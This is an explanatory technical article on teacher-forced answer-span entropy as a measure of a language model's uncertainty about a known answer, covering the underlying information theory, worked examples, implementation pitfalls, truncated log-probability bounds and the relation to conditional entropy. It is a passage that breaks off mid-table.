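# Measuring a language model's uncertainty about a reference answer with teacher-forced entropy

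## Next-token distributions, entropy and teacher forcing

Answer-span entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about an answer that the researcher already knows. The researcher gives the model a question, often with some reasoning about it, and then feeds in the answer one token at a time. At each token, the model predicts what comes next, and the researcher records how spread out that prediction is. Answer-span entropy is the average of these values over the whole answer. The higher it is, the more continuations were likely at a typical point in the answer.

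The number is an estimate of the conditional entropy H(Y|C), a quantity from information theory, where Y is the answer and C is the context, meaning everything the model has read before the answer begins. So far, researchers have mainly used it to study written-out reasoning, repeating the measurement after each step to see whether it falls. Making or judging such a measurement requires a few ideas from language modelling and statistics.

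### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, often with a space attached. Most English words are single tokens, but words in other languages are more often split into several. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Models also split text differently, so the same answer can be four tokens long in one model and six in another.

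The textbook's running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". To keep the arithmetic small, Jurafsky and Martin pretend that the model's vocabulary has only four tokens. The network first gives each token a raw score, or logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. This gives the next-token distribution, which is 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real distribution has tens of thousands of entries or more, nearly all of them close to zero.

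To write text, software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. Suppose it picks "all". In the textbook's example the next distribution then gives "the" 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. The probability that the model continues with "all the" is the product of the two steps, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same holds for an answer of any length:

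P(y₁, …, yₙ | C) = P(y₁ | C) × P(y₂ | C, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | C, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. Because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, a long text gets a low joint probability even when each token is likely. Ten tokens at 0.8 each have a joint probability of only 0.11. For this reason researchers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, and often divide the sum by the number of tokens to compare long answers with short ones.

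### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An outcome with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and less likely outcomes have higher surprisal. In the example, "all" has a surprisal of 0.82 nats and "that" has a surprisal of 2.53 nats. When probabilities multiply, their surprisals add, so "all the" has a surprisal of 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08 nats.

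Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, or H = −Σ p log p. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* is one recent paper that defines surprisal and entropy together. For the four-token distribution, the sum is as follows.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
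| all | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| your | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.28 |
| that | 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.20 |
| **Entropy** | | | **1.21** |

If all four tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the maximum for four outcomes. If one token had all the probability, the entropy would be zero. Raising e to the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely options. Since e^1.21 is about 3.4, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely options. After "all", the entropy drops to 0.71 nats, or about two options.

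The maximum entropy rises with vocabulary size. Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020) point out in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty* that a uniform distribution over 10,000 outcomes has an entropy of 9.21 nats, while one over 100,000 has 11.51. Comparing raw entropies across models with different vocabularies is therefore risky. Some papers also use base-2 logarithms and report entropy in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the 1.21 nats above would be 1.75 bits.

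Surprisal is a property of one particular token, while entropy is a property of the whole distribution and does not depend on which token actually comes next. For example, a distribution that puts 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of three others has a very low entropy of 0.17 nats. If the correct token is one of the three, its surprisal is very high, at 4.61 nats, because the model is confident in a wrong token. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) illustrates the same property with two different predictions that have identical entropy, since shuffling the probabilities among the outcomes does not change entropy. This is easy to forget when the input is a correct answer. The answer determines the positions where the researcher measures entropy, but low entropy at a position does not mean that the model gave the correct token there a high probability.

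### Teacher forcing

Teacher forcing began as a way to train networks. During training, a model reads real text and predicts the next token at every position. If the text is "for all the" and the model's best guess after "for" is "the", the training procedure penalises the error, then supplies "all" before the next prediction. The model therefore always predicts from the correct history, even after a wrong guess. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal et al., 2016) credits the term to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one element at a time.

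In the Shannon game, which Jurafsky and Martin use to explain language model training, one player picks a passage and the other guesses it word by word. After a wrong guess, the first player reveals the right word, so the guesser always predicts the next word from the true text so far.

In free-running generation, the opposite of teacher forcing, each token the model produces becomes part of its own input. Small errors can then compound, because the model is soon continuing a text unlike those it saw in training. Lamb and colleagues found that after 500 steps, the internal states of a network trained for vocal synthesis occupied a clearly different region under free running than under teacher forcing. They studied small recurrent networks, and the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. The distinction still applies to current models and matters for measurement, because under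 teacher forcing the prediction at the fifth token of a known answer is conditional on the first four being exactly as given, even if the model would hardly ever have written those four.

To turn the training method into a measuring method, one leaves out the training. The weights stay fixed, a chosen text goes in, and the researcher reads the prediction at each position. A single run of the network, known as a forward pass, is enough. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) sets out the steps for a context of n tokens and a target text of m tokens:

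1. Join the two into one sequence and pass it through the model. The final target token can stay out, since nothing after it needs predicting.
2. The output is a grid of logits with n + m − 1 rows, one for each position, and one column for each token in the vocabulary.
3. The last m rows hold the predictions for the m target tokens. Softmax turns each row into a distribution.

The prediction for each target token is in the row of the token before it. For the first target token, this is the row of the last context token, which is computed from the context alone.

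One pass is enough because, in models of this type, the row at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so later answer tokens cannot affect it. If each word of the running example is one token, the context has five tokens and the target "all the" has two. The researcher feeds in the first six tokens and keeps the last two rows, whose entropies are 1.21 and 0.71 nats. Their mean, 0.96 nats, is the answer-span entropy. Free-running generation would need a separate prediction step for each new token, and sampling would add randomness.

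Evaluations of language models routinely score fixed texts this way. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics with three possible answers per question, feeds each answer to the model by teacher forcing, adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens and adjusts for length. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge that models hold but do not express, describes the technique as particularly useful for a correct answer that the model never generated. The study also rebuilds the special tokens around the answer so that the sequence looks just as it would if the model had written the answer itself, since a model may respond differently to text that is merely pasted on.

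CompMath-MCQ could score options this way only for open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It had no access to closed models' logits, so it used their generated text instead. Computing entropy requires even more access, because it uses the full next-token distribution at each position, while an answer's log probability needs only one number per position.

### Two ways to grade a confidence score

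Researchers often hope to use a number such as entropy to decide which of a model's answers to trust. Two statistics are common for checking whether this works, and they measure different things.

The first is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two correct answers have entropies of 0.1 and 0.4 nats, two incorrect ones have 0.3 and 0.9, and lower entropy is taken to indicate a correct answer. The correct answer has the lower entropy in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.3, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every entropy would not change it.

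The second is expected calibration error (ECE), which requires the score to be a probability. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. To compute ECE, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and is ideally zero.

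Pavlovic works through nine images that a model labels as cat, dog or toad, using bins 0.2 wide. Only three bins have anything in them:

| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.67 | 0.200 |

The weighted average is 0.104. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model was overconfident. With so few images, the result also depends heavily on where the bin edges fall. Sensitivity to binning is one of the most common criticisms of ECE in larger studies too.

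A good result on one statistic does not guarantee a good result on the other. In another of Pavlovic's examples, a model sees ten images, seven of them cats, and answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because identical scores cannot distinguish the three mistakes from the correct answers. A score can also rank answers perfectly while its stated probabilities are all far too high. Entropy in nats is not a probability, so AUROC can be computed from it directly, but calibration error requires first converting it into a probability of being correct.

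### Where the measure comes from

Averaging next-token entropy over a text predates the current interest in reasoning models. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (May 2020), Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues looked for ways to judge a machine translation without a human translation to compare it with. One candidate was the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step, averaged over the sentence. They reasoned that a translation is likely to be good if most of the probability sits on a few words at each step, and likely to be poor if the model could almost as well have picked any word. Answer-span entropy uses the same formula, but they averaged over the translation the system itself had produced rather than over a reference answer.

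Later that year Xu and colleagues used token entropy to study how two summarization models, PEGASUS and BART, behave on two collections of news articles, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. They compared the points where a model reproduced a two-word sequence from the article with the points where it wrote a new one. On CNN/Daily Mail the median entropy was 0.95 nats for sequences already in the article and 2.27 for new ones. On XSum the gap was narrower, at 1.20 against 1.75. Token entropy therefore tended to be lower when a model was reproducing the article's wording, although here too the text was the model's own. To make the two models more comparable, the researchers kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, which lowers the entropy whenever the discarded tail is long.

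In August 2025, Guo proposed moving from a model's own output to a known answer in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*. The method averages token entropy over the reference answer under teacher forcing to gauge how much information a chain of reasoning provides about the correct answer beyond what the question already contains. Guo hoped that recognising an unhelpful step while the model was still writing would make it possible to stop early or discard that line of reasoning.

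## Computing the entropy of an answer span

Guo's procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the context C: the question, any reasoning so far, and any words that lead into the answer.
2. Append the reference answer and note which token positions it occupies.
3. Run the scoring model, the model whose uncertainty is of interest, once over the whole sequence.
4. At the position that predicts each answer token, apply the softmax to the logits of the full vocabulary.
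5. Compute the entropy of each resulting distribution.
6. Average these entropies over the answer.

For an answer with tokens y₁, …, yₘ and a vocabulary V, the formulas are:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v | C, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ln p(v | C, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summing over every token v in V

answer-span entropy = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₘ) / m

Guo labels the second quantity H(Y|C), but it is an average over positions in one answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) defines conditional entropy over every answer the model could give.

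In pseudocode, counting positions from zero:

```
context_ids = tokenize(context)             # n tokens
answer_ids  = tokenize(answer)              # m tokens
logits = model(context_ids + answer_ids)    # row i predicts token i + 1
rows   = logits[n - 1 : n + m - 1]          # the m rows that predict the answer
logp   = log_softmax(float32(rows))
H      = -sum(exp(logp) * logp)             # over the vocabulary, one value per row
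return mean(H)
```

The log_softmax function computes log probabilities directly. Taking the softmax and then the logarithm can fail because very small probabilities round to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### A three-token answer

One problem in Guo's paper is to find the probability that a randomly chosen positive multiple of 45 below 1,000 has two digits. Of the 22 such multiples, only 45 and 90 have two digits, so the answer is 1/11. Suppose the tokenizer splits this into "1", "/" and "11", and the scoring model makes the following invented predictions.

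| Answer token | Next-token distribution | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "1" 0.50, "2" 0.25, "0" 0.25 | 1.040 |
| / | "/" 0.98, "in" 0.02 | 0.098 |
| 11 | "11" 0.90, "22" 0.10 | 0.325 |
| **Mean** | | **0.488** |

Most of the entropy comes from the first token. Some of it may be uncertainty about how to write the answer rather than about its value, since "2" could be the start of 2/22 and "0" the start of 0.0909. The measure includes both kinds of uncertainty.

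The easiest mistake is to read the rows at the answer tokens' own positions, n to n + m − 1, instead of the rows one position earlier. This drops the prediction of "1" and adds the prediction of whatever follows "11". If the model is certain that the answer ends there, the mean becomes (0.098 + 0.325 + 0) / 3, or 0.141 nats. The code still runs and the result looks plausible, but the mean leaves out the most uncertain prediction. A simple check is to print each answer token beside the top few predictions from the row used for it. In an easy case, such as a context that already states the answer, the token should be among those predictions.

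The same printout shows tokenization problems. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a context that ends in a space can make the model predict the answer from an unusual token sequence. Some tokenizers split every number into digits, which would turn "11" into two tokens and change the average.

### The scoring model

The entropy measures the uncertainty of the model that reads the text, which need not be the model that wrote it. Guo used Qwen3-8B to score solutions written by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B. This puts all the solutions on one scale and avoids the need for full distributions from GPT-4o, which aren't available. However, a low value means that Qwen3-8B is fairly certain after reading GPT-4o's reasoning, and GPT-4o itself may have been more or less certain. Guo lists relying on a single scoring model as a limitation.

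Small scoring models can still be useful. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of only the first token after a model stops thinking, and used it to decide when to cut the reasoning short. A 1.5-billion-parameter model worked well enough to decide when to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 4-billion-parameter model could do the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a small trial on eight competition problems. This suggests that a small model can often detect when uncertainty has settled, though it doesn't show that a given entropy value, such as 0.5 nats, is equivalent across models.

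### What comes just before the answer

If the context stops in the middle of a chain of reasoning, the model is likely to continue reasoning. The entropy at the first answer position then mostly reflects uncertainty about how the next sentence begins rather than about the answer. Adding a cue such as "The final answer is" to the end of the context fixes this by making an answer likely to come next.

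Wang and colleagues compared entropy after a line break within the reasoning with entropy after the special marker that ends a model's thinking. Only entropy after the marker tracked how often the model would answer correctly. They suspect that entropy after a line break depends on whether the model is halfway through a step or about to start a new one. They also tried adding "The final answer:" after the marker. Two older models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, needed these words for the entropy to be informative. Two newer models didn't, although the words still made early stopping slightly more efficient.

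Guo's formula places the answer directly after the latest reasoning step, with no cue that an answer comes next. At early steps, some of the entropy may therefore come from the probability the model assigns to further reasoning. Methods that score a model's own trial answers face the same problem. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes methods of this kind that prompt the model for an answer before scoring its tokens.

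The cue has to suit the kind of answer. Wang and colleagues used an opening square bracket as the cue when they tested software tool calls, which had to start with one. The cue becomes part of the context, so it should stay the same across the steps and problems being compared.

The chat template matters for similar reasons. Chat models are trained with special markers around each turn, and reasoning models usually have another marker between the thinking and the answer. If that last marker is missing, the answer appears inside the thinking. The template should be the scoring model's, even when a different model wrote the reasoning. Text from another system may also arrive without its markers. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026), a study of models that reason about images, had to handle three output formats: thinking between markers, thinking in a separate field, and no explicit thinking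 field.

### Which tokens count as the answer

Many mathematics datasets put the final answer in a LaTeX box, a command with curly brackets around the answer. Once the box is open, the closing bracket is often nearly certain. Including such tokens lowers the mean entropy without changing the model's uncertainty about the answer itself. If the example span had three extra formatting tokens with zero entropy, the mean would fall from 0.488 to 0.244 nats.

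*ODAR* (2026), a method for deciding how much computation a question needs, leaves out start, end and padding tokens for this reason, though its score uses the log probabilities of the chosen tokens rather than entropy. *VIG* (Luo, Yi and colleagues, 2026) likewise masks out format tags and padding when averaging token entropies over a chain of reasoning.

But formatting tokens are not always predictable. After "The final answer is", a model may split its probability between a plain number, a dollar sign and a box. The first position would then have high entropy even if the model would give the same value in every format. The simplest fix is to include the opening bracket in the cue and start the span at the first token of the value.

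Units need similar care. If the reference answer is "12 cm", the entropy at the position after "12" reflects uncertainty about whether "cm", "centimetres" or nothing comes next. A study of numerical reasoning would usually leave the unit out, unless it also tests whether the model can supply the right unit. The reference answer should also use the scoring model's usual notation. A model that writes all its fractions in LaTeX will be uncertain about "1/11" because of the notation, even if it can solve the probability problem.

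Whether to include the end-of-text token is a harder choice. Its entropy reflects the model's uncertainty about whether the answer is complete, which matters when one answer is the beginning of another, as 1 is of 11. But the token is often very predictable, and including it in the example with an entropy of zero would lower the mean to 0.366 nats. Either convention works if it is applied to every answer. The effect is largest for short answers, so mixing them would distort a comparison between short and long answers.

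### Temperature and rounding

Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. People often generate text at lower temperatures. Wang and colleagues, for example, generated reasoning at 0.6, and Raghu and Pandev used 0.7. A temperature of 0.7 would lower the mean in the worked example from 0.488 to 0.392 nats. For measuring the model's own uncertainty, the natural setting is 1, with no filter that removes unlikely tokens. The reasoning can be generated at a different temperature.

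Rounding has a smaller effect. Models usually run in 16-bit formats such as bf16, which stores only seven bits for the fractional part of a number. The order of additions changes the rounding, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so the same text can have slightly different probabilities from one run to the next. Luo and colleagues put the rounding error in 16-bit entropy calculations at around 0.001 nats.

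*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the text that models generated under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In one bf16 example, the top two next tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91% in one run, but "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64% in another. Because the model always picked the top token, the two texts diverged from there. For one reasoning model, such divergences contributed to a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in accuracy on a set of competition problems.

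Entropy is much less sensitive to a swap of this kind. The five tokens that Yuan and colleagues list contribute 0.936 nats to the entropy in the first run and 0.949 in the second. Teacher forcing also prevents the difference from growing, because the next token in the input is the same in both runs. But regenerating the reasoning may produce a different chain and therefore a different context, so it is important to save the original text.

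Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers before the softmax, as in the pseudocode, avoids adding more error at the last stage but cannot recover precision lost earlier in the model. Yuan and colleagues instead recommend keeping the weights in 16 bits and doing all the calculations in 32. The added precision is worth the extra computation when the differences of interest are around 0.01 nats or less, but it matters little for a drop from 1 nat to 0.2.

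### Mean, sum or maximum

For the example, the mean is 0.488 nats, the sum is 1.463 and the maximum is 1.040. The sum grows with the length of the answer, so long and short answers are hard to compare. The mean corrects for length, but it can hide one uncertain token among many certain ones. If one token in a 20-token answer has an entropy of 2 nats and the other 19 have 0.02 each, the mean is 0.119 nats, the same as if every token had an entropy of 0.119. The mean therefore doesn't show that the model's uncertainty is concentrated on one token, which may be the one number that matters.

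Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, found this problem in long chains of reasoning. They wanted to pick out good training examples, and tried scoring each chain by its mean entropy, its total entropy, or the total over only the 0.5% of tokens with the highest entropy. They then trained a model on the top-scoring 20% of examples and averaged its accuracy over seven sets of mathematics problems:

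| Selection rule | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 23.9 |
| Highest mean entropy | 25.5 |
| Longest | 29.1 |
| Highest total entropy | 29.2 |
| Highest total over the top 0.5% of tokens | 31.3 |

Total entropy did only slightly better than length alone, so much of its advantage over the mean may come from favouring long chains. The experiment also treats high entropy as a sign of a useful example. Its texts are very long, whereas in a three-token answer the top 0.5% of tokens is less than one token. The results are good evidence that averaging can dilute a signal, but they do not show which summary is best for a short answer.

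Taking the maximum is also unsafe, since it depends entirely on one position, which may be a formatting choice. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) trained a small network to detect false or unsupported statements from token probabilities. Averaging the network's internal signals over the strongest 15% of positions worked best. Averaging over all positions scored 1.8 points lower, and taking the maximum scored 2.4 points lower. They combined learned signals rather than raw entropies, so the result may not carry over.

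Wang and colleagues instead used the entropy of the first token alone, which would be 1.040 nats here. They warn that it may be a weak guide for long outputs such as computer code. For a short reference answer, the mean is a reasonable default, as long as the researcher also saves the entropy of every token so that the other summaries can be computed without running the model again.

### When only the top 20 tokens are available

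*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that the OpenAI and DeepSeek interfaces gave log probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and only for text the model had generated. The second limit rules out teacher forcing with a reference answer. Other software accepts supplied text but still returns log probabilities for only a short list of tokens at each position.

Let q be the probability missing from the list, K the number of tokens on it and |V| the vocabulary size. The listed tokens contribute −Σ p ln p to the entropy, and the missing tokens contribute an unknown amount between two limits:

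- At least −q ln q, the value if all the missing probability belonged to a single token. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) uses this lower limit.
- At most q ln((|V| − K) / q), the value if the missing probability were spread evenly over all the other tokens. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) derives its upper bound this way.

If 5% of the probability is missing and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, the entropy lost is at most 0.05 × ln(149,980 / 0.05), or about 0.75 nats. The loss can be this large because thousands of unlikely tokens each have a very high surprisal.

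A third approach is to rescale the listed probabilities so that they sum to one. Shapiro and colleagues do this, as do Raghu and Pandev. The table compares the approaches for a list that holds 95% of the probability and has an entropy of 1 nat after rescaling.

| Treatment of the missing 5% | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.00 |
| Rescale the top 20 | 1.00 |
| Count it as one token | 1.15 |
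| Spread it over the rest of the vocabulary | 1.74 |

The true value lies between the last two. Counting the missing part as one token is better than ignoring it, but can still give a value 0.6 nats too low.

The worst case is probably rare. Shapiro and colleagues found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. At 99.7%, leaving out the other tokens loses at most about 0.05 nats. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between top-20 entropy and the exact value. This is strong evidence that top-20 entropy usually preserves the ranking of positions from certain to uncertain, but weaker evidence that the values themselves are accurate. The correlation would be the same if every value were too low by a fixed amount or percentage.

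Truncation could also distort a comparison between reasoning steps. An uncertain model tends to spread more probability outside the top 20 tokens, so truncation is likely to remove the most entropy early in the reasoning, when entropy is high. The measured drop in entropy would then be smaller than the real one.

### Reporting the result

Another researcher can reproduce the number only if the paper describes every choice that affects it. For the worked example, a sufficient description might be:

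> The scoring model is Qwen3-8B, run with 16-bit weights, a 32-bit softmax over the full vocabulary, temperature 1 and batch size 1. The context consists of the model's chat template, the question, the first k reasoning steps, the end-of-thinking marker and the words "The final answer is". The answer span is 1/11, without brackets, units or an end-of-text token. The result is the mean token entropy over the span, in nats.

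The paper should also explain how it divided the reasoning into steps, name the exact versions of the model and software, and publish the reasoning. If it used a short list of tokens, it should give the list's length and explain how it handled the missing probability. Raghu and Pandev set a good example by listing their prompts, temperature, random seed and the number of log probabilities they collected. They also give their formula, which shows that they rescaled the top 20 and used base-2 logarithms, so their values are in bits and can't be compared directly with Guo's.

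Saving the settings in the same file as each entropy value avoids two problems found in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026), a study of how much model outputs vary between runs. The study tested several numerical formats, but its saved files did not always record the precision of the confidence calculation, so it could not confirm afterwards whether every softmax had used 32-bit numbers. In three of its older comparisons, the batch size had also changed between conditions, so the study could not attribute the differences to the factor it meant to test.

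### Cost compared with sampling

Sampling is much slower than a single forward pass, and it usually needs many answers. Wang and colleagues found that generating one answer took more than 50 times as long as computing their single-token entropy, including the cue. Stopping based on the number of different answers worked well only with at least 16 samples each time. A short reference answer adds a few tokens to the entropy calculation, which should make little difference to the comparison.

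Their figure applies when the model has just generated the reasoning and still has its intermediate results in memory. Measuring the entropy then takes about as long as generating one more token, and took under 0.1 seconds with 8,000 tokens of context. A separate scoring model has to read the whole context first. In Luo and colleagues' training runs, a second pass over each response added about 17% to the time per step, although that pass was shorter than the first because it left out the image.

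Keeping logits for the whole context can use too much memory. With 8,000 positions, a vocabulary of 150,000 and 32-bit numbers, the logits take up 4.8 gigabytes. The three rows for "1/11" take up less than 2 megabytes, so it is better to keep only those.

To measure entropy after every reasoning step, the researcher can keep the model's intermediate results for the reasoning and process only the new text each time. The researcher must remove the cue and the reference answer from memory before adding the next step. Otherwise the answer will still be in the model's context at the next measurement, and its presence alone will lower the entropy.

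## How the average relates to the conditional entropy H(Y|C)

Conditional entropy accounts for every answer the model could give, while answer-span entropy averages the next-token entropies along a single answer chosen by the researcher. Both are calculated from the model's next-token distributions. They are exactly equal in some cases, but in others the average is about 20 times as high as the conditional entropy.

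A small invented model shows where the differences come from. All its answers have two tokens. The first is "a" with probability 0.9 or "b" with probability 0.1. After "a" the second token is certain, and after "b" it is one of four equally likely tokens. The model therefore has five possible answers, one with probability 0.9 and four with probability 0.025 each.

### The chain rule

For a particular context c, the entropy over whole answers is:

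H(Y | C = c) = −Σ P(y | c) ln P(y | c), summing over every possible answer y

In the example, the likely answer has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and each of the other four has 3.689. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 4 × 0.025 × 3.689, or 0.464 nats.

Nobody can list the answers of a real model this way. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 8 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences of just three tokens. The chain rule for entropy gives the same total from token entropies, in four steps:

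1. The surprisal of an answer is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, because their probabilities multiply.
2. Entropy is the average surprisal of the answers the model generates, so it equals the average surprisal at position 1, plus the average at position 2, and so on.
3. At any position t, hold the earlier tokens fixed and average the surprisal over all the tokens that could come next. The result is the token entropy at t.
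4. Average that token entropy over the possible earlier tokens, in proportion to how often the model generates them.

As a formula:

H(Y | C = c) = Σₜ E[Hₜ(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Here Hₜ is the token entropy at position t, and E is an average over beginnings that the model itself generates. In the example, the entropy at the first position is 0.325 nats. At the second position it is 0 after "a" and 1.386 after "b", which averages to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.139. The total is 0.464 nats, as before.

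The rule is exact only if the answer includes the token that ends it. In the example, every answer is certain to stop after two tokens, so the end token adds no entropy.

### Estimating the total from sampled answers

The chain rule still contains an average over all possible beginnings, which the researcher can estimate by sampling answers from the model and adding up the token entropies along each one. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2026) proves that this sum is an unbiased estimate of the entropy over whole answers, provided that entropy is finite. The average over many samples therefore approaches the true value, though a single sample can be far from it. In the example, the sum is 0.325 for an answer that starts with "a" and 0.325 + 1.386 = 1.711 for one that starts with "b". Weighting these sums by their probabilities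 gives the true entropy, 0.9 × 0.325 + 0.1 × 1.711 = 0.464.

Their proof follows the four steps above but also allows for answers of any length. The total is therefore an infinite sum over positions, and an answer that has ended contributes zero at every later position. Whether an answer has ended before position t depends only on the tokens before t. With those tokens fixed, the average surprisal at position t is zero if the answer has ended and the token entropy if it hasn't. Because no term is negative, swapping the infinite sum and the average doesn't change the result.

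The total surprisal of the sampled answer is a simpler unbiased estimate. It uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, whereas token entropy averages over every token that could have been sampled at that point. Replacing a random quantity with its average, given what is already known, is called Rao-Blackwellization, and statisticians use it to make estimates less noisy. In the example, the surprisal of a sampled answer is either 0.105 or 3.689 nats, with a standard deviation of 1.08, compared with 0.42 for the sum of token entropies.

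Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, applied this idea to KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. They compared a GPT-2 model before and after training it to write positive film reviews. The estimates with and without the method both averaged 6.76, but the method reduced the standard deviation for a single sample from 0.16 to 0.11. It adds little computation because the model already produces the full next-token distribution. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, used the same method to estimate a model's entropy over the next few tokens, and found that two to four samples gave a stable estimate.

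Both papers also include a proof that the token-level estimate is never noisier than the simple one, but this claim is false. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample for KL divergence, and one for entropy is easy to construct. Suppose an answer starts with "a" with probability 0.8, followed by one of four equally likely endings, or with "b" with probability 0.2, followed by a single certain ending. Each of the five answers then has probability 0.2, so every sample has a surprisal of ln 5, or 1.609 nats, which equals the true entropy. The sum of token entropies is 1.887 nats for answers starting with "a" and 0.500 nats for the one starting with "b". This sum is still correct on average, but it varies between samples, while the simple estimate is constant.

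The argument holds at each position separately, but it fails for the sum because surprisals at different positions can cancel out. In the counterexample, a likely first token always leads to an unlikely second one, and averaging at each position removes this cancellation.

Such cases seem to be uncommon in practice. Re and colleagues tested the method on entropy and six other quantities, and it reduced the variance in every configuration. In the best case, it reduced the variance as much as taking 17 times as many samples would. They also show that an optimally weighted mix of the two estimates is never noisier than the simple one, although the weight usually has to be estimated too.

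### One path through a tree of answers

The most important difference between answer-span entropy and the theorem's setting is that the researcher supplies the answer instead of sampling it. Huang and colleagues proved the theorem for answers that the model samples at random, so it does not cover a reference answer from a dataset or the model's single most likely answer. In the example, always taking the most likely token would give 0.325 nats on every repetition.

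Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, describe the difference using a tree. The context is the root, each branch is a possible next token, and each complete answer is a path from the root to a leaf. Adding up the token entropies along one path measures the model's uncertainty at each step towards that answer. The entropy of the whole tree also includes the uncertainty on other branches. In their example, "foo" and "bar" each have a probability of 0.49 after the prompt. The sum for an answer starting with "foo" includes the model's uncertainty between the two words, but not its uncertainty about what would follow "bar".

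The value from a single path can therefore be too low or too high. Forcing an answer that starts with "a" gives 0.325 nats, which is 30% too low because it leaves out the entropy of the four endings after "b". Forcing an answer that starts with "b" gives 1.711 nats, nearly four times the true value, because it counts that entropy as if the model always took this unlikely branch.

The error is small or zero in several situations:

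- The answer has one token, and the model is certain to stop after it. The first token entropy depends only on the context, so it is the same for every reference answer. A multiple-choice question with a single-letter answer is close to this case.
- The model is equally uncertain on every branch. If both "a" and "b" led to four equally likely endings, any path would give the correct total.
- The reference answer has nearly all the probability. If "a" had a probability of 0.99, forcing it would give 0.056 nats and the true entropy would be 0.070. The absolute error is tiny, although the value is still 20% too low.

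The worst case is a model that is confident in a wrong answer. Suppose again that "a" has a probability of 0.99, but the correct answer starts with "b". Forcing the correct answer gives 1.442 nats, about 20 times the true entropy of 0.070, so the model looks very uncertain when its output is almost certain. This high value may be useful for some purposes, since it signals that something is wrong with the answer, but it is not an estimate of H(Y|C). It also depends on the unlikely branch having more than one ending. With only one, the forced value would be 0.056 nats, and the model's confidence in the wrong answer would look like confidence in the right one.

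Comparing two contexts with the same reference answer removes some of the error but not all of it. Suppose a step of reasoning raises the probability of "a" from 0.9 to 0.99 and leaves the endings unchanged:

| | Before the step (nats) | After the step (nats) | Drop (nats) |
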